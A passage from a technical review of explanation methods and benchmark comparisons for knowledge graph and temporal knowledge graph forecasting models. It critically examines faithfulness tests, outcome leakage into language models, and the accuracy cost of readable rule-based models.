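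The steps use the model's vectors to choose similar facts, but the simple model learns from the graph. A path can therefore be typical of the neighbourhood without affecting the embedding model's score. To test for this, Wehner and colleagues removed each explanation from the training data, retrained the model and measured the MRR of the predictions, using 30 predictions and ten runs. A lower MRR means the removed facts mattered more. The table shows some of the results, including those for one of KGEPrisma's three versions, the one that uses HSIC-Lasso for feature selection.

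| Graph and model | Nothing removed | Random nearby facts removed | Kelpie | KGEPrisma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Kinship, TransE | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Kinship, ConvE | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Neither method is always best. The test also removes every fact in an explanation, however many there are, which favours longer explanations. KGEPrisma's clearest advantage is speed. It was about 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie on the Kinship dataset.

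All methods failed for TransE on FB15k-237, a graph of general knowledge. Most of the predictions were facts linking an entity to itself, such as Virginia Tech being its own campus. Wehner and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised these facts, so there were no supporting facts to find.

*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) starts from paths of up to three facts between the subject and the answer. It removes the names to get rules, keeps the rules with high confidence, and combines their confidences with noisy-or to score each fact. The confidences come from the graph, as in TLogic, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the embedding model uses the rules behind it. To connect the rules to the model, eXpath retrains copies of the subject and answer without certain facts, and drops paths whose removal doesn't lower the model's score.

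They removed the selected facts for 100 predictions, retrained the models and averaged the results over five runs, three models and four graphs. The figures are relative falls in MRR:

| Facts removed per prediction | Kelpie | eXpath | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.376 | 0.494 | 0.553 |
| Up to four | 0.590 | 0.663 | 0.709 |

Part of eXpath's lead may come from having more facts to choose from. It can select facts about either the subject or the answer, while Kelpie considers only facts about the subject, and the test covers predictions in both directions. The last column is also hard to interpret because the combined method keeps whichever explanation does better in evaluation, so random variation alone would give it some advantage.

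*LinkLogic* (Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues, 2024) builds a separate substitute model for each prediction. It adds small random changes to the subject and answer vectors 1,000 times, each time recording the embedding model's score for the prediction and for nearby paths. It then fits a weighted sum of the path scores to the prediction's score, and the paths with positive weights become the explanation.

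To explain the prediction that Leopold Mozart is Maria Mozart's parent, the method gave the most weight (0.983) to the fact that Maria is Leopold's child. When the researchers excluded this reversed copy of the prediction, the main path, with a weight of 0.550, went through Maria's mother, Anna, who was married to Leopold. The explanation therefore depends on which paths the method may use, even though the embedding model is the same.

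Fidelity here means R², the share of the variation in the model's score that the substitute reproduces. It was 0.70 for the Mozart prediction but averaged only 0.29 for true facts. On average, the substitute therefore missed more than two thirds of the variation, although Kumar-Singh and colleagues call their fidelity "consistently high".

None of these three methods accounts for dates. KGEPrisma, for example, compares stored vectors, but RE-GCN's vectors change every day. An adaptation would have to compute the vectors for each past fact as of that fact's date and add time gaps to the paths.

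### Testing without a known answer

Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation for an embedding model's forecast, so Kumar-Singh and colleagues wrote down what would count as a good explanation for 6,260 parent–child links, such as a path through a sibling. LinkLogic's top-ranked path agreed with this benchmark about 40 percent better than a simple ranking of paths by the model's own scores.

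The benchmark tests whether the reasons make sense to people, but an embedding model may not use such reasons to make its predictions. In a version of the data with no sibling relation, LinkLogic explained a prediction about Anne Frank's mother with the false statement that Anne was married to her sister Margot. The researchers suggest that the model had used "spouse" in place of "sibling". If so, the explanation may have accurately reflected how the model made the prediction, even though the statement was false.

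*GRAINSACK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) presents GRainsaCK, a software library for comparing explanation methods on static graphs under the same conditions. The library trains the embedding models, selects their best predictions, runs Kelpie and other methods, and scores the explanations. It also includes three datasets with known explanations. One covers French royal families, with ratings from users, and the other two are artificial graphs generated from rules. Even on the artificial graphs, a model could predict a fact correctly without having learned the rule that generated it.

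To score an explanation, GRainsaCK prompts a language model to predict the embedding model's answer, once with the explanation and once without it. The explanation gets 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. Two helpful and two harmful explanations have the same average score as four that make no difference, so the library also reports how often each score occurs.

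This measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer, not whether the listed facts produced it. An explanation of the Merkel forecast that mentions a call to Obama could just reveal the answer. Barile and colleagues show how to use and extend the library but don't report a comparison of explanation methods.

### Comparing RE-GCN with a transparent model

A rule-based model can suggest which events to test in an embedding model. In the Alexis T. forecast for step 334, CountTRuCoLa's strongest rule relied on an event at step 330, an expression of intent to meet, which fell just outside RE-GCN's window. Gastinger and colleagues suspect that RE-GCN ranked the correct answer only eighth because its window excluded this event.

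To test this explanation, researchers could train perhaps ten copies of RE-GCN with each window length and compare the answer's ranks. A single retraining with a four-step window wouldn't be enough, because the rank might improve through random variation between training runs. It might also improve because of other events at step 330, so the researchers would then delete the expression of intent from the input of the four-step models and rerun them. If the explanation is right, the answer should rank higher with the longer window and fall back after the deletion. If it rises but doesn't fall back, something else caused the improvement.

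A quicker check would be to keep the existing model and move the event to step 331, much as Yu and Ha moved Netanyahu's. If the answer still ranked near eighth, the window alone probably wouldn't explain the gap.

Since one query could be an exception, the comparison should also cover many queries for which CountTRuCoLa's strongest rule relies on an event three or four steps old. If the window matters, RE-GCN's accuracy should drop much more sharply than CountTRuCoLa's when the event is four steps old rather than three.

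## Can a language model supply the explanation?

A language model can turn rules and past events into a sentence anyone can read, such as "Merkel will probably consult Obama because they spoke by telephone in July." Researchers also use language models to forecast events from a written list of earlier ones, or to propose the rules behind a forecast. Analysts can test a proposed rule by counting how often it held in the data, but a sentence explaining a forecast doesn't come with such a count.

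### Forecasting from a written list

*GenTKG* (Liao, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model up to 50 past events as text and asks it to complete the next one. *GenTKG* selects these events using one-event rules learned by TLogic's method. For the Merkel query, the list would start with her earlier consultations and continue with events that match the most confident rules, such as her telephone calls. The language model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned for this task on only 1,024 examples, then writes the missing name.

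These are the ICEWS14 results, in percent:

| Method | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TLogic | 33.2 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 with recent events, not fine-tuned | 25.8 | 51.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B with recent events, not fine-tuned | 32.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B with rule-selected events, not fine-tuned | 35.0 | 57.5 |
| GenTKG: Llama 2 with rule-selected events, fine-tuned | 36.9 | 53.5 |

GenTKG's first choice is right more often than TLogic's, but its top ten choices include the correct answer less often. Liao and colleagues blame the shortfall on the limited number of events that fit into the prompt.

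The prompt includes an instruction to answer "without any explanation". A user can read the 50 events but can't see which of them determined the answer. The rules don't show this either, because they are used to select the events, not to choose the answer.

The sample prompt also contains an event that a forecaster could not have used. The question is whom someone called Abdulrahman will praise or endorse on day 270, and the correct answer is "Citizen (Nigeria)". The list of events includes Abdulrahman's appeal to Nigerian citizens on the same day. If the test prompts also included same-day events, GenTKG's scores are too high.

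Wang (2026), in *Temporal Evidence-Parameter Co-Alignment for LLM Reasoning over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, adjusts both the evidence and the language model to the date of the query. The method, TEPCA, selects chains of events that lead back in time from the query, along with individual facts. It scores each fact by comparing its relevance to the query with its general prominence:

score = log( share given the query / share from prominence alone )

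A fact with shares of 0.20 and 0.05 scores log 4 ≈ 1.39. A fact about a country that is always in the news might have shares of 0.30 and 0.40. It would score log 0.75 ≈ −0.29 and rank lower, even though its share given the query is larger.

Ordinary fine-tuning of this kind adds the same small correction to the model's weights for every input. TEPCA multiplies parts of the correction by gates that depend on the word and its date, so the model can treat "Germany" differently in different periods. A gate with a raw value of 0.5 multiplies its part by tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46, and one with a negative raw value multiplies its part by zero.

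TEPCA scored 37.1 percent Hits@1 on ICEWS14, compared with 36.1 for GenTKG in the same table. Replacing the gated correction with an ordinary one lowered TEPCA's score to 34.7 percent. Removing the selected chains lowered it to 33.9, and removing the selected facts lowered it to 31.8, so the choice of evidence mattered at least as much as the gates.

The prompt includes the individual facts as text, but a graph network compresses the chains into one vector, so a reader can't tell how the model used them. Wang's evidence for interpretability is a heat map of how many gates were open for each word of some question-answering texts. The map shows that the gates vary with the input, but not which events led to a forecast.

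### Proposing and revising rules

A language model can also write rules for another program to apply. *Large Language Models-guided Dynamic Adaptation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called LLM-DA that does this. It first mines rules from the training data with random walks like TLogic's. It then gives ChatGPT these rules and the relations whose names are closest in meaning to the one in the query, and ChatGPT writes more rules.

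LLM-DA then measures each rule's confidence on newer data. ChatGPT revises any rule that scores below 0.01, using examples mined from the newer data. This happens five times. The printed formula for confidence is inverted, dividing the number of cases that fit the body by the number that fit the whole rule, but the text describes the usual measure.

In one test query, the task was to predict whom China would consult on 5 December 2014. The correct answer, Japan, ranked fifth before the revisions and first afterwards. A rule combining an appeal or request with an intent to meet had also moved from fifth to first.

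On ICEWS14, LLM-DA had an MRR of 0.450 with rules from the training period alone, 0.457 with rules from the newer validation period added, and 0.471 with the revisions. Other methods usually reserve the validation data for choosing settings. The comparison also lacks a version that uses only the mined rules from both periods, so it doesn't show how much ChatGPT's own rules contributed.

This is the safest of the three uses for explanation. Anyone can count how often a rule held, and a rule that names no entities can't simply repeat a memorized outcome. The rules still need checking, because one of the "high quality" examples in the revision prompt predicts a visit from another visit on the same date, which a forecaster wouldn't yet know about.

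The rules also don't fully determine LLM-DA's forecasts. On ICEWS14, the final score is 0.9 times the rule score plus 0.1 times the score of an embedding model such as RE-GCN. The embedding score has no fixed range in the printed formula, so its influence can be much larger than a tenth. Suppose Obama has a rule score of 0.8 and an embedding score of 2, and Hollande has 0.6 and 5. Obama's total is 0.92 and Hollande's is 1.04, so Hollande ranks first although Obama has the higher rule score.

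### Editing the evidence

Fan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, let a language model change the evidence for each forecast. Their method, IGETR, has three stages:

1. A graph network scores the candidates. For each leading candidate, it follows the links with the highest attention weights back to the subject, which gives a path of up to three events.
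2. The language model DeepSeek-V3 receives 30 of these paths with the candidates' scores. It keeps, removes or revises each step.
3. A Transformer converts the edited paths into vectors and computes the final scores.

IGETR's Hits@1 on ICEWS14 was 35.7 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for CaORG, the graph model it builds on. When Fan and colleagues removed the editing stage, accuracy fell on both datasets they tested.

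An event that DeepSeek-V3 keeps is still evidence from the data. Removing a step leaves only recorded events, though they may no longer form a connected chain. For a revised step, Fan and colleagues require the new entity and relation to exist somewhere in the graph, the entity to have the same type as the old one, and the dates to stay in order. They don't require the new event itself to be in the graph.

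Suppose that in one path Merkel consulted Hollande on 1 August and Hollande telephoned Obama on 5 August. DeepSeek-V3 could replace Hollande with David Cameron, then the British prime minister. The edit would pass every test, because Cameron is in the graph, he is also a national leader, and the dates haven't changed. But the graph might not contain either of the edited events. Because the last stage uses the edited path, an explanation that cites it would be faithful to the model and still describe events that never happened.

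A program could look up every revised event in the graph and label any it doesn't find. Some of the labeled events may be real ones that the dataset missed, so an analyst would need to look for a news report before using or rejecting each one.

Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes changed a correct but unusual path into a more plausible but false one, and sometimes introduced names from outside the graph. They describe both problems as infrequent but give no rate. *Explainable reasoning over temporal knowledge graphs by pre-trained language model* (2025) introduces TPNet, which can generate paths for entities with no recorded history, and those paths need the same label.

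### Scoring written explanations

*Towards Explainable Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores the explanation as well as the forecast. A model receives a possible future event between two parties and some past events that connect them. It answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" and explains why. The explanation score measures how closely the model's text resembles a reference explanation, which GPT-4o wrote from a draft that already contained the intended answer.

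The table shows some of the ICEWS14 results. F1 measures the accuracy of the answers, BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore compares the meanings of words. GETER, Jiang and colleagues' own method, gives a fine-tuned Mistral model an extra vector computed from RE-GCN's embeddings.

| Model | Past events in the prompt | F1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 40.0 | 22.9 | 79.3 |
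| Mistral, fine-tuned | No | 66.8 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | Yes | 71.2 | 38.8 | 84.0 |
| GETER with Mistral | Yes | 79.1 | 40.2 | 84.7 |

Mistral's explanations resembled the reference explanations more closely than GPT-4o's did on both measures, even when Mistral was given no past events. Any event it cited in that case must have come from memory or guesswork. A model can therefore score well by learning how the references are usually worded, so a high score doesn't show that the cited evidence is real.

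The F1 column shows that Mistral gave most of its correct answers even without the events that a good explanation should cite. GETER's F1 falls only from 79.1 to 72.1 without the written events, because it still has the vector. Its explanation can therefore describe a sequence of events in plain language even when much of the answer depends on the vector's numbers, which nobody can interpret.

An explanation is easier to score when it describes something a reader can inspect. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) used language models to put rules from graphs without dates into words. Three annotators compared each explanation with its rule and rated its correctness and clarity from 1 to 5. In one round they also counted missing and invented items, and found about one invented entity for every five explanations. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 4.67 for correctness and 4.70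 for clarity on 100 rules.

Some errors were subtle. When Gemini had to infer the type of entity a rule covered from three examples, it output "tennis player" because all three came from tennis, but the rule applied to professional athletes in general. A similar mistake with the telephone rule might change "one party" to "one head of government", which would sound right in the Merkel case but misstate the rule.

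Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li also used Gemini as a judge. Its correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' scores, which is high enough to help find weak explanations but too low to replace human checks. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that language-model judges often overestimate how well a text agrees with its source.

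### When the model may know the outcome

A language model's training data may include reports of the events of 2014, so the model may have recalled a correct answer instead of predicting it. The explanation would then be a justification for the recalled answer.

One way to test whether a model is remembering events is to replace names with numbers, which makes the events harder to recognise. Liao and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on ICEWS14. With rule-selected events, Hits@1 was 21 percent with names and 26 percent with numbers. With recent events, the figures were 18 and 16 percent. They conclude that the result eases the concern about leaked outcomes. It is evidence against widespread recall, but an average can't show whether the model remembered particular events, and names also let the model use legitimate background knowledge.

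Fan and colleagues instead replace calendar dates with labels such as "day 1512" to try to make DeepSeek-V3 rely on the logic of the path. But they also instruct it to use its "external knowledge", and they leave the names in the prompt.

When asked for the answers directly, with real dates, DeepSeek-V3 ranked the correct one first for only 5.2 percent of the ICEWS14 queries. This shows that it can't easily recall an answer from thousands of possible names. IGETR, however, gives it a short list of candidates, and recognising a familiar outcome is easier than recalling one.

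One of their examples shows how a real date can lead a language model to use knowledge of the period. When asked to whom Obama would make a statement on 23 October 2018, the model suggested Stacey Abrams and Beto O'Rourke, who were candidates in that autumn's US elections. The recorded answer was Russia, so the model was wrong, but such knowledge could produce correct answers to other queries.

Outcomes can also leak into IGETR before the editing starts. In the first stage, a language model describes every entity, and the graph network's initial vectors come from these descriptions. A description of Ashraf Ghani could call him president of Afghanistan, though he took office only in late September 2014. Hiding the query date doesn't remove that information. Running IGETR without the descriptions would show how much they help, but not whether the help comes from later events.

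The cleanest test for recall uses events that happened after the training text of every language model in the comparison was collected. The GDELT test sets from August and September 2026, described earlier, allow this for models with an earlier cutoff. If a language model is much less accurate on new events than on old ones, and a rule-based model shows no similar drop, recall is a likely reason for the difference.

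### Checking the citations and the reasons

Temporal knowledge graphs make it easy to find events that a language model has invented. If each explanation must list its evidence as quadruples, a program can check whether each one is in the graph. An explanation of the Merkel forecast that cites four events, three of them in the graph, would score 3/4.

*Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) applies a similar check to text. For one of the methods it compares, a program first confirms that a quoted passage occurs word for word in the source. A language model then checks whether the passage supports the claim. In forecasting, the second step would flag an explanation that cites a real but irrelevant telephone call as evidence of a coming trade dispute.

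Even a real and relevant event may have had no effect on the forecast. In the invented example from the start, a program explained a forecast with a telephone call, although the model had only counted consultations. A language model that receives only the query, the answer and the history could easily give the same explanation. It would do better with a record of the computation, which for TLogic means the rules that fired, their confidences, the ages of the events and the scores of the other leading candidates. A program could then check every number in the text against the record.

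When a language model makes the forecast and also writes the reasons, there is no such record. Researchers can instead delete the cited events from the prompt, ask for a new forecast, and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of uncited events. Suppose that deleting the cited events changes 30 of 100 forecasts and deleting the others changes 28. The explanations would be almost useless as a guide to which events mattered, however well they read. If the numbers were 60 and 10, the cited events would clearly matter more, although the stated reasons for their importance could still be wrong.

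Those reasons need to be tested separately. If the model writes that Merkel will consult Obama because their call was recent, researchers can date the call three months earlier and leave everything else unchanged. If the forecast stays the same, that would be evidence against the stated reason, unless other recent contacts could have led to the same forecast.

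## Does an explainable model forecast less accurately?

A rule-based model can use only the patterns its rule language can express, while a neural network can combine thousands of weak signals that nobody has defined. This suggests that the models that are easiest to read make the least accurate forecasts. Gastinger and colleagues say that TempValid's neural component makes it more accurate but less interpretable.

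The revised version of *CountTRuCoLa* compares its rule-based model with eleven other methods and two simple baselines on nine datasets. All forecasts are single-step, and the scores use time-aware filtering. The table shows the MRR of five models. "Memory" means a model ran out of memory, and "time" means it didn't finish within seven days.

| Dataset | CountTRuCoLa | CognTKE | TLogic | RE-GCN | Recurrency Baseline |
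|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 0.450 | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.421 | 0.374 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.328 | 0.352 | 0.296 | 0.326 | 0.287 |
| GDELT | 0.238 | memory | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.245 |
| YAGO | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.765 | 0.822 | 0.909 |
| WIKI | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.823 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| smallpedia | 0.644 | 0.534 | 0.595 | 0.594 | 0.605 |
| POLECAT | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.198 |
| ICEWS, 1995–2022 | 0.214 | memory | 0.186 | 0.182 | 0.211 |
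| wikidata | 0.609 | memory | time | memory | time |

CountTRuCoLa beats RE-GCN on all eight datasets that RE-GCN could process, though by only 0.002 on ICEWS18. It also beats TLogic on all eight, by as much as 0.144 on YAGO. The accuracy gap between two readable models can therefore be larger than the gap between a readable model and an embedding model.

CognTKE displays weighted paths but scores candidates with a neural network. It scores 0.005 to 0.031 higher than CountTRuCoLa on four datasets. Gastinger and colleagues write that CountTRuCoLa ranks in the top three on every dataset, but it is fourth on ICEWS18, behind CognTKE and two embedding models, DiMNet (0.339) and TiRGN (0.337).

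Which model is more accurate depends partly on the metric. On ICEWS14, the rule-based model CountTRuCoLa ranks the correct answer first for 36.0 percent of queries, compared with 31.4 percent for RE-GCN. But RE-GCN ranks the correct answer in the top ten slightly more often, for 62.7 percent of queries against 62.0 percent.

CognTKE ranks the correct answer in its top ten for 64.5 percent of these queries. The supplement to *CountTRuCoLa* labels this lead over the rule-based model as not statistically significant. That appears to be a mistake, because the test statistic is 19.8 and the chosen threshold of p < 0.001 requires at least 10.8.

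Uneven tuning may also have helped CountTRuCoLa. Gastinger and colleagues searched for its best settings on each dataset, but on the newer datasets they ran DiMNet with settings reused from similar datasets. With its default settings, CountTRuCoLa scores 0.312 on ICEWS18, below RE-GCN, and 0.630 on smallpedia, still higher than any other model in the comparison.

### A baseline that predicts repetition

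The last column of the table comes from a method with no neural network and almost no training. Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, introduced it to check whether complex models had learned anything beyond repetition. Its main part scores each candidate by when the same fact held before:

strict score = Σ 2^(λ(k − t)) over the past steps k when the fact held / the same sum over all past steps

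Here t is the time of the query, and λ sets how quickly old facts lose weight. In the paper's example, the footballer Marta played for Umeå IK from 2005 to 2008 and for Los Angeles Sol in 2009, and the task is to forecast her club in 2010. With λ = 0, the formula only counts years, so Umeå gets 4/9 = 0.44 and Los Angeles gets 1/9 = 0.11. With λ = 1, Los Angeles gets 0.50 and Umeå gets 0.47, so her latest club ranks first.

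Counting past wins works better for predicting the winner of the Bundesliga, the German football league. Bayern Munich won five of the nine titles from 2001 to 2009, and VfL Wolfsburg won only the last. With λ = 0, Bayern is well ahead, but with λ = 1 the formula would put Wolfsburg first because its one title is the most recent. The baseline therefore uses validation data to choose a separate λ for each relation.

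The strict score is zero for any fact that has never held, such as a player joining a new club. A second, relaxed score covers these cases with the share of all the relation's past facts that have the candidate as their object. The baseline combines the two:

score = α × strict score + (1 − α) × relaxed score

Overall results were best with α at 0.99 or higher, so the relaxed score mostly breaks ties and ranks new answers. It matters much more for a few relations, such as place of death. Because a person dies only once, the strict score alone had an MRR of 0.007 for this relation on YAGO, compared with 0.175 for the relaxed score.

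When Gastinger and colleagues compared this baseline with eleven published methods, it had the highest MRR on GDELT and YAGO and the third highest on WIKI. The next table suggests why by showing the share of test facts that had held before and how much CountTRuCoLa, which also uses other kinds of rules, improves on the baseline's MRR.

| Dataset | Held one step earlier | Held at any earlier time | CountTRuCoLa's lead |
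|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 93% | 93% | 0.000 |
| WIKI | 86% | 87% | 0.013 |
| smallpedia | 71% | 72% | 0.039 |
| GDELT | 2% | 65% | −0.007 |
| ICEWS, 1995–2022 | 11% | 63% | 0.003 |
| ICEWS14 | 11% | 52% | 0.076 |
| ICEWS18 | 11% | 50% | 0.041 |
| POLECAT | 7% | 43% | 0.058 |

The other rules help most on the three datasets where the fewest facts repeat. They add almost nothing on YAGO. Almost half of its test queries are about two relations, playing for a club and being affiliated with one, and the answer is usually the same as the year before. For queries about prize winners and deaths, every method that Gastinger and colleagues examined had an MRR of 0.20 or less, and they doubt that the dataset contains enough information to do better.

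Even so, several complex models failed to learn repetition. Gastinger and colleagues counted the YAGO queries where the correct answer had also been true the year before, but the model ranked first an answer that had never been true. There were 34 such errors for TimeTraveler, 149 for xERTE, 286 for CEN (an embedding model similar to RE-GCN) and 525 for RE-GCN. In 147 of its 149 errors, xERTE returned the entity in the query as its own answer, as in "John is married to John". TimeTraveler predicted that the Baseball Ground, a stadium, played for Derby County. RE-GCN did choose footballers and clubs, but the researchers could identify no pattern in its errors.

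A high score on YAGO or WIKI therefore mainly shows that a model has learned which facts persist. Readable models do as well as opaque ones on these datasets, but this is weak evidence of how well either kind forecasts change. Zhang and colleagues also question forecasting tests in general, asking whether success on redundant facts and a narrow range of interactions reflects real forecasting ability.

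Political events are less repetitive, but crude methods do surprisingly well on them too. *A Multi-Expert Structural-Semantic Hybrid Framework for Unveiling Historical Patterns* (2025) includes a baseline that needs no training and ranks entities by how often they have interacted. It runs in less than ten seconds and matches some graph-based models on ICEWS14.

A low score can mean either a weak model or unpredictable data. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts* (2026) separates the two by testing models on artificial graphs. An "oracle" that predicts from the probabilities used to generate each graph gives an upper limit on accuracy. Nobody knows that limit for ICEWS14, so it isn't clear how far above 0.45 any model could score.

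### Memory, time and hardware

The four TGB 2.0 datasets (smallpedia, POLECAT, wikidata and the long version of ICEWS) also test whether a model can handle a large graph. In *TGB 2.0*, Gastinger and colleagues limited each method to 40 GB of GPU memory and seven days. They used Nvidia A100, V100 and RTX8000 GPUs, with up to 1,056 GB of RAM.

On wikidata, RE-GCN and CEN ran out of GPU memory even with much shorter vectors and histories. TLogic didn't finish in seven days even with rules limited to one event. EdgeBank was the only method that finished, with an MRR of 0.535. It is a baseline that predicts that entities which interacted before will do so again, whatever the relation.

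The *CountTRuCoLa* experiments ran later on different hardware. CountTRuCoLa used up to 20 threads of a 48-core AMD processor, with a 500 GB memory limit and no GPU. CognTKE, DiMNet and TempValid used an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU with 48 GB. The table gives total running times in hours, including training and testing. Only large differences in running time mean much, because the methods ran on different machines.

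| Dataset | CountTRuCoLa | TLogic | RE-GCN | CognTKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLECAT | 3.8 | 38.5 | 12.7 | 116 |
| ICEWS, 1995–2022 | 76.7 | 35.7 | 31.8 | memory |
| wikidata | 12.0 | time | memory | memory |

CountTRuCoLa is the only model in this table that finished on wikidata, and on POLECAT it took about a thirtieth of CognTKE's time. On the long ICEWS dataset, however, it took more than twice as long as TLogic or RE-GCN, although Gastinger and colleagues describe the times as comparable.

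A rule-based model may still be unable to handle large graphs. TempValid finished on only two of the nine datasets, YAGO and ICEWS14. It ran out of memory or time on four others and crashed on POLECAT, wikidata and the long ICEWS dataset, apparently because some numbers were too large for its storage format.

High scores are also easier to achieve on wikidata than on the other datasets because each correct answer is ranked against only 1,000 sampled candidates. In a test on smallpedia, the Recurrency Baseline with default settings had an MRR of 0.486 against all entities, 0.608 against candidates sampled by TGB 2.0's method and 0.734 against random candidates. CountTRuCoLa's MRR of 0.609 on wikidata would probably be lower against all entities.

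### Scores that don't belong in the same table

Liu and colleagues report an MRR of 0.430 for TLogic on ICEWS14, while the *CountTRuCoLa* table gives 0.425. The first score comes from a split with 13,222 test facts and the second from one with 7,371, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Lei and colleagues mix scores from the two splits in *CID-TKG*. Their training, validation and test sets are the same sizes as those in *CountTRuCoLa*, but they take their baseline scores from earlier papers, including 0.430 for TLogic. The error is small, but it is half of CognTKE's lead over CountTRuCoLa on the same dataset.

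Filtering can have a much larger effect. RE-GCN's MRR on WIKI is 0.515 in the unfiltered tests described earlier and 0.787 in the *CountTRuCoLa* comparison. Much of the difference probably comes from filtering, because many WIKI queries have several correct answers. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting with Neural ODE* reports unfiltered, static and time-aware scores separately, which makes it easier to find the right one for a comparison.

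Tie-breaking matters especially for rule-based models, since candidates supported by the same rules often get the same score. If Obama ties with four others for first place, ranking him first contributes a reciprocal rank of 1 to the MRR, while using his average rank in the tie, which is 3, contributes only 0.33. *INFER* uses the best rank, so Gastinger and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

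*CountTRuCoLa* excludes 20 methods from its comparison. It leaves out RE-NET and CyGNet because they produce only multi-step forecasts, CluSTeR because it has no time-aware scores, and TR-Rules because it uses a different version of ICEWS14. It leaves out eight methods, including ALRE-IR and TECHS, because their developers provided no code to reproduce the results. One of the eight is L2TKG, an embedding model with a reported MRR of 0.474 on ICEWS14, which is higher than any score in the comparison. The exclusions may therefore make the readable model look stronger than it is.

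Published code doesn't always reproduce the published score. DiMNet's developers report 0.457 on ICEWS14, but Gastinger and colleagues got 0.414 when they ran the code. DiMNet is ahead of CountTRuCoLa on the published score and well behind it on the rerun, so whether readability reduces accuracy depends on which score a reader uses. Undocumented settings may explain the difference. TempValid's score on YAGO fell even further, as described earlier, while CognTKE's rerun score on ICEWS14 matched the published one exactly.

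### Where complex models lead

The strongest evidence that complexity improves forecasts comes from political events, where CognTKE leads. Gastinger and colleagues suggest that it leads because it can follow paths of up to four steps and combine several of them, whereas each of CountTRuCoLa's rules uses at most one past fact. A readable model may be able to gain some of this advantage, since longer rules also improved TLogic's forecasts on ICEWS14.

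Newer embedding models have a larger lead. *CHE-TKG* reports an MRR of 0.519 on ICEWS14, 0.388 on ICEWS18 and 0.274 on GDELT for its own model, and 0.505, 0.377 and 0.266 for HisRES, another embedding model. The *CountTRuCoLa* comparison includes neither model, and both score well above every method in it on these three datasets.

Differences in evaluation are unlikely to explain CHE-TKG's lead over CountTRuCoLa. RE-GCN scores almost the same in both papers, with 0.424 and 0.421 on ICEWS14 and 0.326 in each on ICEWS18. Even if a rerun lowered CHE-TKG's score on ICEWS14 by as much as it lowered DiMNet's, CHE-TKG would still score 0.476, above CountTRuCoLa's 0.450.

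However, CHE-TKG shares graphs among a day's queries, which might inflate its scores. Every query comes from a real event, so the shared graphs could contain clues about who will be active that day, which an analyst with a single question wouldn't have. Running the model on one query at a time would show how much the sharing raises the scores.

Lei and colleagues' models also depend on readable rules. When they replaced the facts selected by TLogic's rules with the subject's most recent facts, *CID-TKG* had an MRR of 0.449 on ICEWS14, while the rule-based version they used for comparison had 0.503. The rules select much of the useful evidence, but the neural network combines it in a way that nobody can read.

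The newest leading models on the largest datasets are small. *EdgeReMIND* (2026) introduces a baseline that memorises past links and scores 0.269 on the long ICEWS dataset and 0.640 on wikidata, where each run takes 20 to 35 minutes. *ClockRace* (November 2026) reports 0.345 and 0.671 on the same datasets. Its model for the ICEWS data has only 34,438 trained parameters, while an embedding model with 200 parameters for each of the 87,856 entities would need more than 17 million for its entity vectors alone. A small model takes less computing power to run, but its forecasts aren't necessarily easier to explain.

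### The cost on each dataset

The last table compares the better of CountTRuCoLa and the Recurrency Baseline with a leading model of another kind. A positive gap means the other model is more accurate.

| Dataset | Readable model | Other model | Gap in MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | Both, 0.909 | CognTKE, 0.906 | −0.003 |
| WIKI | CountTRuCoLa, 0.827 | CognTKE, 0.832 | 0.005 |
| smallpedia | CountTRuCoLa, 0.644 | EdgeReMIND, 0.614 | −0.030 |
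| POLECAT | CountTRuCoLa, 0.256 | CognTKE, 0.287 | 0.031 |
| GDELT | Recurrency Baseline, 0.245 | CHE-TKG, 0.274 | 0.029 |
| ICEWS18 | CountTRuCoLa, 0.328 | CHE-TKG, 0.388 | 0.060 |
| ICEWS14 | CountTRuCoLa, 0.450 | CHE-TKG, 0.519 | 0.069 |
| wikidata | CountTRuCoLa, 0.609 | ClockRace, 0.671 | 0.062 |
| ICEWS, 1995–2022 | CountTRuCoLa, 0.214 | ClockRace, 0.345 | 0.131 |

On YAGO, WIKI and smallpedia, a user loses little or no accuracy by choosing a readable model, because most facts persist and a simple rule can predict that. On POLECAT the loss is moderate, and CognTKE's paths at least show part of the evidence. The loss is similar on GDELT, but the best readable forecast there only predicts that past events will recur.

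The clearest evidence for a trade-off comes from ICEWS14 and ICEWS18. On these datasets, CHE-TKG's MRR is 15 to 18 percent higher than CountTRuCoLa's, but a user can't trace CHE-TKG's scores back to individual events.

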